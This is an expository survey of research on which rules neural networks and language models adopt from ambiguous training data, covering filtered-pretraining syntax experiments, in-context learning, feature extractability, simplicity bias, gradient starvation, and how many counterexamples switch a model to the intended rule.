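Counting direct evidence can't show whether a model needs it, so Warstadt removed it from the pretraining text and trained new models on what remained. Doing this experiment on children would be unethical. An automatic parser flagged every sentence that had more than one verb a rule could move and also had either a question mark or an auxiliary before its subject. Warstadt estimated that the filter caught 99 percent of the direct evidence. Only about half of the sentences it removed were direct evidence, but they made up only 1.7 percent of the written text. Warstadt replaced the missing words with other filtered text of the same kind.

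The experiment compared 48 models, half trained on filtered text and half on unfiltered text. The text was either written English or film and television subtitles, in amounts from 1 million to 1 billion words. Filtering had no visible effect on scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 other grammatical contrasts, so it did not damage the models' grammar in general.

For questions, Warstadt checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct version than to one with the wrong auxiliary in front. When trained on at least 100 million words, both groups did well on the standard examples. However, the incorrect versions often contained an improbable pair of words, such as "that playing", and a model can reject those without knowing which auxiliary belongs in front. In examples without this cue, the models still did well when both rules gave the same question. When the rules disagreed,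 the models often did worse than a simple program that predicts each word from the previous four. Warstadt suggests that they used a mixture of heuristics, including the first-verb rule.

In slides for a later talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt described the effect of filtering as slight and limited to written text. Indirect evidence was enough to learn the hierarchical rule "only in the best case", and it is an open question whether the model that succeeded would do so again in a new run.

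The design can estimate how much the removed sentences matter, which a corpus count can't do. It can't show what happens without direct evidence, because a filtered text of 100 million words would still contain about 100 examples. It also tested which finished question a model assigns a higher probability, and a model could pass that test but still choose the linear rule when fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that a model's success is informative about children only if the model had no large advantage over a human learner, and a billion words is a large advantage.

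Filtering also leaves open which of the remaining sentences do the work. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing. Let f be a loss that is high when the model only weakly prefers grammatical sentences of some kind. Removing sentence i from N training sentences changes f by approximately

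(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ,

where q is the gradient of f with respect to the parameters, gᵢ is the gradient of the model's loss on sentence i, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A large positive value marks a sentence that supports the preference.

For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues excluded the direct evidence, ranked the other sentences with a scaled version of this estimate, and retrained the model without the top 60,000, about 2.5 percent of the text. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than after they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences that supported a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. The influential sentences also shared structure with the phenomenon far more often than the random ones. For the contrast between "themselves" and "itself" after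 a subject with a relative clause, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

This is good reason to think that indirect evidence has specific effects, at least in models with 67 million parameters. However, the largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, where the score may have depended on a few surface patterns.

### Choosing a rule from a prompt

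A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. A prompt has room for so few examples that they nearly always fit several rules.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave 16 labeled examples to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one prompt, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then labeled positive restaurant reviews, which showed whether they were using sentiment or topic. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base version tended to use surface features such as shared words, while the version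 trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

The researchers then tried to steer the instruction-trained version toward the less usual feature, which it had followed on 30.5 percent of test items. Replacing half of the examples with counterexamples raised this rate by 21 points. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long", raised it by 24 points, and adding a written explanation after each example raised it by 34. Results varied widely by feature. Meaningful labels raised the rate from 29 to 96 percent when the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or fiction, but had no effect when it was shared words. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompt may work partly by helping a model recognize a task it already knows.

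Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, prompted language models with eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense inflection. Most of the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models could do the tasks on ordinary test items, but their scores on disambiguating items varied widely, and model size did not explain the differences. Models with more code in their pretraining text did better on average. CodeLlama beat the larger Llama 2 on question formation, but it had also had extra training on demonstrations, so code may not explain the whole difference. Asking the models to reason step by step about sentence structure often raised their scores on ordinary items but not on disambiguating ones.

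Ambiguous examples still cause errors in newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that accuracy was consistently higher when the examples pointed to a single rule than when they were ambiguous. The gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examined the internal layers of models that had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which was wrong. Both the correct operation and the misleading one could be read from the middle layers, yet the model could still answer with the wrong one. These examples contradict each other rather than fitting several rules, but the result suggests that a model can represent the right rule and still fail to select it.

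### Whether fine-tuning teaches the rule or elicits it

Ambiguous examples can't teach a model to prefer the hierarchical rule, since they fit the linear rule equally well. Perhaps fine-tuning only elicits a rule that the model already has. The speed of fine-tuning fits this view. In 2022 experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the pretrained models mastered the ordinary items in a fraction of one pass through the data, while the networks trained from scratch needed 15 to 20 passes.

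Another of their experiments counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that fine-tuning elicits a general knowledge of passives from pretraining. They fine-tuned mT5 to make English sentences passive and to copy German ones, then asked it for German passives, which require changes of case and a verb at the end. mT5 had been pretrained on a great deal of German text, so it should have produced German passives if it had such general knowledge. It never got a whole sentence right. It put the correct noun first but then followed the English steps, even inserting the English words "was" and "by". The model had learned those steps from the fine-tuning examples, but its ability to find the object of a German sentence came from pretraining.

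Models also acquire a preference for using phrase structure, which Warstadt reports grows with the amount of pretraining. Mueller and Linzen changed the pretraining text while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed, and their models learned different rules, which is further evidence that the preference comes from pretraining. So fine-tuning can teach a new operation, while pretraining largely determines which version of it the model adopts.

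Outside researchers can't repeat that comparison on commercial models whose pretraining text is secret. In their study of prompts, Mueller and colleagues could not even rule out that the models had trained on the test sentences.

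## Which of two equally predictive features a model uses

Training data can be ambiguous in tasks other than grammar. If every triangle in a set of images is red and every square is blue, a classifier can fit the labels by shape or by color. Shape and color are features, which are properties of the input that a model could use to choose a label. Discussions of which feature a model uses often merge three different notions.

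A feature's predictiveness is how often it agrees with the correct label. Its extractability is how easily a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal representations. Simplicity is a property of the rule that turns the feature into a label. For example, "positive if the value is above zero" is simpler than a rule with four thresholds. In the example of triangles and squares, the color rule and the shape rule are equally predictive and equally simple, but color and shape can still differ in extractability, which depends on the network as well as the data.

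Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors. In the upper layers of untrained image networks, color was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of the features matched perfectly, so that either one gave the right label. After training, color was much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before. In some layers, the less readable feature became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label.

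In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 ones and zeros to test directly which feature a network uses. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute, and the other half carried a difficult one, based on exclusive-or, that it could not. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the difficult one, which shows that it could learn the difficult feature. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80 percent of the time, the network preferred it, even though the difficult one was still more predictive.

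Unlike the image data, these training data favored one rule, the one based on the difficult feature. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26 percent of examples, and the difficult feature is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The network still followed the other rule because its feature was easier to extract.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* measures how much of the intended feature remains in a classifier by retraining only its last layer on data in which the misleading correlation doesn't hold. In their second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the difficult feature only from networks that were using it.

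A model can also use both features. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, separate which feature a learner finds easier from how it combines features. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. Its answer shows whether it favors color or shape. If the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep", diamonds have both names, so a learner looking for a single rule will use color and answer "dax". A learner that compares the green circle with remembered examples favors neither name, because the circle shares its color with one example and its shape with another. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks favor particular features and also generalize by similarity to examples.

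### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had offered it as a reason large networks generalize well, usually without defining "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature.

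In one of their data sets, each example has 50 coordinates. On one of these, the linear coordinate, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so one boundary separates them. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four boundaries. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. A network that used all 50 could keep its decision boundary farther from the examples, which would make it less sensitive to small changes in the input.

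The trained networks used only the linear coordinate. When Shah and colleagues replaced its values with values from randomly chosen examples, the networks' performance fell to chance. Doing the same to the other 49 coordinates made essentially no difference. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, the networks similarly relied on the digit.

The networks kept relying on the linear coordinate even when this reduced their accuracy. The researchers made that coordinate uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could reach at most 95 percent accuracy, while a rule based on any one banded coordinate could still reach 100 percent. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

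These results come from data built to have one very simple feature, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that they hold more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier work used partly artificial data because it had no general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Counting straight pieces gives little help in predicting what a language model will learn, because it is hard to say how many a rule about Spanish or sarcasm would need.

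### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a model learns, and gradient starvation is one explanation of why it doesn't learn the other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account.

The mechanism follows from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1 and a network output f, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yf)). The size of its gradient with respect to f is

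1 / (1 + exp(yf)).

When the network gives both classes equal probability, yf is 0 and the gradient is 0.5. Once the network has used one feature to raise yf to 5, the gradient is about 0.007, some 75 times smaller. The example then contributes almost nothing to learning its other features, even though they could still make the network more robust.

The formal version assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. Let zⱼ* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training, and let sᵢ be a measure of how strongly feature i appears in the network's initial response to the training data. Feature i starves feature j if

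dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature i leaves the network less responsive to feature j. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when the same examples contain both.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the network's parameters with a penalty on the square of its outputs. This penalizes very confident outputs, so one feature cannot reduce the gradient to almost nothing. In a small demonstration, a network separated two crescents of points with a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not help, but spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that used both axes.

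The theory is harder to apply to the syntax experiments. Murty and colleagues' transformers moved to the hierarchical rule long after they had fit their training data, so learning one rule first did not permanently prevent them from learning the other. The theory's assumption that a network stays close to its initial state may not hold during such long training.

### Feature strength in text classifiers

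In 2026, researchers tested whether one number per feature could predict which of two features a language model would use. They chose 37 features of text, from capital letters and a planted word to hedging, sycophancy and lying. Each feature has two values, so a pair of features gives four kinds of passage. Two kinds form the training set and the other two form the disambiguating test. For language and code, the design looks like this:

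| Passage | Role | Label under the language rule | Label under the code rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | Training | X | X |
| English prose | Training | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | Test | X | Y |
| English code | Test | Y | X |

A model fine-tuned on the first two kinds labeled the test passages by language.

The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions, for example once on Spanish code against English prose and once on Spanish prose against English code. They ran the resulting 1,326 contests mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. One Claude model wrote most of the passages, using the same list of topics for both classes. Another checked that each passage had the intended values of both features.

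The score for a contest uses log-odds. If a model gives probability p to the label that fits the language rule, the log-odds in favor of language are ln(p / (1 − p)), measured in units called nats. The researchers averaged this quantity within each kind of test passage and then took the mean of the two averages:

d(language, code) = ½ (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ is the average for Spanish prose and L₂ the average for English code. Suppose a model gives the language rule's label a probability of 99 percent on Spanish prose and 90 percent on English code. The log-odds are 4.6 and 2.2, and the score is 3.4 nats in favor of language. Using both kinds of passage also cancels any general leaning toward the letter X, which would raise one average and lower the other by the same amount.

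The researchers then looked for a strength s for each feature such that

d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change any prediction.

To test this model of feature strengths, they fitted the strengths to every pair except one and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The prediction was right for 92.4 percent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 percent with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. The contests were also almost perfectly transitive. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4 percent of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7 percent with probes. Passage length predicted the winner only 53 percent of the time, and a predictor based on word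 counts reached about 67 percent.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for anyone training a model to detect such behavior. If the user is seeking approval in every sycophantic conversation in the training set, the detector may learn to recognize approval-seeking users and miss sycophancy toward other users. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, all the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive, but the others mostly remained among the weakest.

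The researcher who ran the project gave about an 80 percent chance that the overall story is correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. AI systems wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. The researcher instead read the AI's reports, ran an automated reviewer and checked that the code reproduced the main numbers. The researcher worried most about the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. An error in them could affect many contests, because each feature appears in about 36 pairs.

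### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

The probe results have a simple geometric explanation. Suppose the average activation for a passage is c + xu + yv, where x and y are +1 or −1 depending on the values of the two features, and u and v are the directions in which the features move the activations. The training classes are then centered on c + u + v and c − u − v, and a probe separates them along the direction u + v. For a test passage with x = +1 and y = −1, the probe's score relative to the midpoint is

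(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and its margin equals the difference between the two features' strengths. Measured activations matched this prediction well, even for odd features such as a random string of characters. A probe's preference is therefore nearly a direct measure of extractability, which also helps predict how many counterexamples a model needs.

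The strengths of the 37 features in fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with their strengths in probes that averaged activations over the whole passage. Fine-tuned models gave much more weight to exact marks, such as a planted string, than the averaged activations would suggest, possibly because attention can find a mark that occurs only once, whereas averaging dilutes it. Consistent with this, differences in activations at the final position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, had a higher rank correlation with fine-tuning strength, at 0.85.

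Each method's ranking of features carried over well to other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlations between Qwen3-1.7B and four models of other sizes or families were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. A feature's strength therefore depends on the training method, and developers can't assume that a probe's ranking will predict what a fine-tuned model learns.

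### Reversals and near ties

Reversing the correlation between two features usually didn't change which one the model learned, but there were clear exceptions, so strengths don't fully determine the outcome. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the training set paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, the model learned confidence instead. Reversal also changed which feature the model learned when the pair was sycophancy and hedging, or sycophancy and the use of parentheses.

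No assignment of strengths can reproduce these reversals, because s(A) − s(B) is the same whichever way the features are correlated. The reversals occurred almost entirely with fine-tuning. The geometric explanation would predict this, because reversing the correlation changes the probe's direction to u − v but leaves the margin between the features at |u|² − |v|². Most reversals involved features with correlated activations, but many such pairs showed no reversal, and the researchers found no conclusive cause.

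Results were also unreliable when two features had similar strengths. About 40 percent of fine-tuning runs in these cases produced a model that gave the same label to nearly every passage. Such a model uses neither feature and scores close to zero. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model favored. The approach also became less dependable with six competing features.

### Reward models and preference training

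The researchers tested whether the ranking applied beyond labeling, using an earlier set of 21 features. They trained reward models on comparisons in which the better response also differed in style. The style features that models had favored over others in the labeling tests also determined what the reward models learned.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, gave similar results. The model learned to behave differently on two kinds of text, for example to be cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. A score of +1 means the behavior always followed the feature that had prevailed in the labeling task, and 0 means no relation. The score was 0.80 with DPO and 0.81 with ordinary fine-tuning. It was 0.83 when the behavior was refusing a request and 0.60 when it was expressing caution.

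This is useful evidence that a labeling test can indicate the result of training, which takes more compute. But the researchers compared the methods on pairs in which one feature was clearly stronger, where the methods are most likely to agree.

### Making the weaker feature win

Making the weaker feature more obvious had a limited effect. In one version, every sentence of the lying passages stated an absurd falsehood, such as that underground engines drive the tides or that the Moon has no effect on rivers. Such changes moved fine-tuned models toward the weaker feature by an average of 3.7 nats, which reversed 58 percent of near ties but no decisive contests. Probes moved by about 0.2 nats, which changed only one of 663 contests.

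Adding a third kind of passage to the training set worked better. In the language and code example, this could mean adding English code labeled according to the code rule, then testing only on Spanish prose. Dasgupta and colleagues used the same design with their purple diamond. The weaker feature then determined the answer on the remaining kind of passage in 69 percent of cases. The method consistently failed when the original gap in strength between the two features exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved safety-related behaviors such as lying.

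A developer can also tell the model which feature to use. The researchers put an instruction in the prompt, for example to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, this made fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most cases in which they had favored the other feature. Models relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the instruction worked well even when it named lying as the feature to use. Inoculation prompting also names a behavior during training, but to suppress it.

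Naming the intended feature had almost no effect on probes that averaged over the passage, even though the instruction came first and could have influenced how the model processed the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but barely changed its representation of the passage. A developer who monitors a model with such a probe therefore can't correct the choice of feature by describing the intended one, and would have to change the training examples.

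## How many counterexamples switch a model to the intended rule

The most direct way to correct a model's choice of rule is to add counterexamples, which are training examples that fit the intended rule and contradict the surface rule. The number needed varies widely. Ten in a training set of 10,000 were enough to switch one pretrained model to the intended rule on one task, while some small networks did not adopt the intended rule even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

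### An idealized calculation

A simple calculation suggests that very few should be enough. It describes an ideal learner that compares two rules using Bayes' theorem, not a neural network. Suppose the learner initially treats the surface rule as a million times more probable than the intended rule, and assumes that 1 percent of labels are wrong. The label of a counterexample then has a probability of 99 percent under the intended rule and 1 percent under the surface rule, so each counterexample favors the intended rule by 99 to 1. After n counterexamples, the odds in favor of the surface rule are

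10⁶ / 99ⁿ.

One counterexample reduces these odds to about 10,000 to 1, and two reduce them to about 100 to 1. With three, the odds are almost even, and with four, the intended rule is 96 times more probable. A much stronger initial preference requires only a few more counterexamples. If the odds start at a trillion to 1, they become even after six.

Ambiguous examples have no effect on this learner's choice of rule, because both rules predict their labels equally well. The influence of counterexamples therefore depends on their number rather than their share of the training set. Three counterexamples have the same effect in a set of a hundred examples as in one of a million.

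The calculation omits a third possibility, that the model keeps the surface rule and memorizes the exceptions. A rule such as "move the first auxiliary, except in these sentences" fits every counterexample in the training set as well as the intended rule does, so the counterexamples favor the intended rule only if the model is biased against long lists of exceptions. If each exception halves the prior probability of the rule with exceptions, the odds between it and the intended rule become even after about 20 counterexamples, compared with about 1,375 if each exception reduces that probability by only 1 percent.

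### Memorized exceptions

Large networks can easily memorize a few hundred exceptions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied the consequences in two image classification tasks. In one, models had to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men. In the other, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds usually appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Blond men and waterbirds on land are counterexamples to the surface rules. The researchers weighted such rare combinations more heavily in training, so that every combination of label and surface feature counted equally.

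Larger models had better average accuracy but did worse on the rare combinations. On the hair task, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4 percent of its worst group in training and 25.6 percent in testing. The widest networks fit the counterexamples without learning what they had in common, making no errors in training but misclassifying more than 60 percent of the worst group in testing.

Lack of capacity can't explain this, because the smaller models learned patterns that worked for every group. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models tend to learn solutions that require less memorization. A surface rule that is right for 90 percent of the examples leaves a network only 10 percent to memorize, while the intended rule might leave more if the intended feature is hard to read reliably. Their simulations supported this account, since greater size reduced accuracy on the rare combinations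 only when the common ones formed a large enough majority and the surface feature was informative enough relative to the intended one.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the effect of memorization in a simple classifier. Each example has an intended feature and a surface feature that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. The surface feature has a larger scale, so the classifier learns it faster. In one version, each example also has its own random numbers. Without these numbers, the classifier learned the surface rule first, then moved to the intended rule because it had no other way to fit the 10 percent of examples that the surface rule got wrong. When the random numbers were included, the classifier used them to fit those examples and kept the surface rule.

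They also prove that a linear classifier can fit every training example and still follow the surface feature on new ones. This happens whenever the surface feature agrees with the label in more than 50.1 percent of the training examples, provided there are enough data and random numbers and the classifier learns the surface feature quickly enough. Counterexamples could therefore make up almost half of the training set without switching the classifier to the intended rule. The theorem does not predict thresholds for real networks, but it shows that a share such as 10 percent is not always enough.

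Evidence of memorization also appears inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that certain neurons were critical for accuracy on the rare combinations but had little effect on the common ones.

One remedy makes better use of the counterexamples already in the data. Bayat and colleagues first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, and record each network's predictions for the half it did not see. A network can't have memorized those examples, so its errors help identify the counterexamples. The main network then trains with a loss that gives more importance to examples the auxiliary networks got wrong. On the hair task, this method raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 95.6 to 92.4 percent.

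### Theoretical thresholds and bounds

A classifier that has no way to store exceptions behaves very differently. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes a classifier with only two inputs, an intended feature Z and a surface feature S, each equal to +1 or −1. It outputs the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S, and training chooses the two weights with a penalty on large values. Suppose that Z always matches the label and S matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2. For any ρ between 0 and 1, the trained weights satisfy

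0 < w_S < w_Z.

The model gives the surface feature some weight but follows the intended feature whenever the two disagree. Given unlimited data, any share of counterexamples above zero is enough to switch the model to the intended rule.

The threshold is higher when the intended feature is imperfect. If the intended feature Z matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, the classifier follows the surface feature whenever ρ > γ, that is, whenever the surface feature is more accurate in training. For example, if the intended feature is right 77.5 percent of the time, the classifier stops following the surface feature only when that feature is wrong in more than 22.5 percent of the training examples. Li's two features are equally easy to read, which may be why the threshold depends only on accuracy, but Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on an easy feature even when a difficult one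 was more accurate.

The harm from following the surface rule depends on the inputs the model receives after training. In one of Li's simulations, the surface feature was right 90 percent of the time in training and the intended feature 77.5 percent. The surface rule was then wrong 65 percent of the time on test data where the surface feature was usually misleading. After the same training, but on test data where that feature was right 85 percent of the time, the surface rule made fewer errors than the intended rule, with an error rate of 15 percent compared with 22.5 percent.

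Another approach is to count the labels needed to eliminate every unintended rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies systems in which a network recognizes concepts in images and logical rules constrain its answers. In the main example, a network has four outputs and must assign each one a different digit from 0 to 3. The rules require only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, but only one is intended.

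A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by supplying the correct digit for some of the outputs. If there are k unintended assignments and each output has r possible labels, identifying the intended assignment requires at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels in the worst case, because q labels can distinguish at most r^q assignments. Here k is 7 and r is 4, so the minimum is two. The first digit leaves two assignments, and the second digit decides between them. The fourth digit would have been useless as a second label, because the first digit already determines it. In the least favorable cases, the researcher needs a label for every output on which the assignments disagree.

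The bound assumes that one conflicting label permanently eliminates an assignment. That is true of the ideal learner in this analysis, but a network might memorize the label as an exception.

### The effect of pretraining

Warstadt and colleagues measured how pretraining changes the share of counterexamples that a language model needs. They used their 20 ambiguous tasks, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which pair each of these linguistic features with each of the surface features:

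- **Linguistic features:** the main verb ends in *-ing*; the sentence has an adjective; it has an irregular past-tense verb; it has the control construction, as in "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep.
- **Surface features:** the sentence begins with "the"; it contains "the"; it has "the" before "a"; it exceeds a certain length; its words have capital initials, as in a title.

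In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in *-ing* and contains "the". One counterexample, "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase", has a positive label but no "the". The researchers replaced 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training sentences with counterexamples. They call this inoculation, but it differs from inoculation prompting, which changes only the prompt in each example.

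The researchers tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words. They pretrained 12 themselves, three on each of four amounts of text. The 13th was the published RoBERTa-base, which had trained on an estimated 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each version on the nine control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at each of the four shares, using three learning rates each time, for a total of 3,471 runs.

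The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and those of the linguistic rule on the disambiguating test:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

With the linguistic rule's labels taken as correct, TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model correctly labels positive and negative, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly labels positive and negative. The surface rule gives the opposite label on every test sentence, so a model that always follows it has no TP or TN and scores −1.

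Across the 20 tasks, models with more pretraining generally switched at a lower share of counterexamples:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, up to 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already partly switched at 0% |

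These ranges cover tasks that differed considerably. When the linguistic feature was an irregular verb and the surface feature was capital initials, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 sentences to adopt the linguistic rule reliably, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The model with the least pretraining eventually stopped relying on the capitals but never adopted the verb rule. Most models preferred the linguistic rule to sentence length without any counterexamples.

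Warstadt and colleagues also found that models needed at least ten times as much pretraining text to prefer linguistic features as to represent them. Models pretrained on 100 million words could pass the controls for all four linguistic features, but models pretrained on as many as 1 billion words usually followed the surface rule when they had no counterexamples. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic rules, and even it often chose the surface rule.

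RoBERTa-base had also trained on kinds of text that the other models had not, such as news and web pages, so the difference between them may reflect the variety of the text as well as the amount.

### Predicting the threshold from extractability

A model's representations can encode two competing features, one much harder to extract than the other. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference predicts how many counterexamples the model needs to switch to the intended rule.

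They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. A classifier trains on the first block of examples and predicts the feature in the next block, then trains on both blocks and predicts the third, and so on. The total cost is

MDL = Σₖ −log₂ p(yₖ | xₖ, classifier trained on earlier blocks),

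where xₖ and yₖ are the inputs and feature values in block k. A classifier that learns the feature quickly predicts the later blocks well, which keeps the total low. The ratio MDL(surface)/MDL(intended) is high when the intended feature is comparatively easy to extract.

They measured evidence as the share of training examples that have the surface feature without the intended one, and varied this share from 0 to 50 percent.

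In the first experiment, small LSTMs classified sequences of ten numbers. The surface feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 360 bits. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which took 290 bits, a 0.1 percent share of counterexamples was enough for a network to make no errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took almost 400,000 bits, networks failed to adopt the intended rule even with a large share of counterexamples.

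The second experiment used 20 sets of generated English sentences, which pretrained models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. One surface feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has this feature and is grammatical. Changing "wound" to "wounds" keeps the feature but makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the new sentence is a counterexample. For each set, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave an almost perfect score.

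The easier the intended feature was relative to the surface feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier, models could learn the intended rule without counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when no surface feature competed with it, so an inability to learn the features does not explain the differences in counterexamples needed.

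This may also explain the results on MSGS, if more pretraining makes linguistic features easier to extract relative to surface features. However, Lovering and colleagues note that they found only a correlation. They suggest testing for causation by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning.

### Two kinds of counterexample

None of the sentences in that second experiment, in training or in the test, had the intended feature without the surface feature. A model could therefore get an almost perfect score by calling a sentence grammatical only when it had both features. Ruling this out requires a second kind of counterexample, a sentence that has the intended feature but not the surface feature.

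In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) had already varied both kinds of counterexample. They used similar number sequences and started with 200,000 ambiguous examples. They then added 0 to 100,000 surface-only counterexamples, which have the surface feature but not the intended one, and 0 to 100,000 intended-only counterexamples, which have the intended feature but not the surface one. Including repeated runs, they trained 1,191 networks.

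Adding surface-only counterexamples improved accuracy on new surface-only cases but had no significant overall effect on accuracy on intended-only cases. Networks learned that the surface feature was not enough for a positive label, but they did not learn that the intended feature was enough. When the intended feature was a pair of identical neighboring numbers and the training set had at most 10 intended-only counterexamples, adding surface-only counterexamples did not reduce errors on intended-only cases, no matter how many were added.

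Adding too few counterexamples could also do harm. With up to about 2,000 intended-only counterexamples, networks tended to replace one surface rule with another. They had treated the absence of the number 2 as a sign of a negative label, and began to treat it as a sign of a positive one. This helped with the new examples but caused errors on ordinary sequences that had neither feature. All the scores improved together only with more counterexamples. A test limited to the kind of counterexample that a developer added would have shown steady progress throughout.

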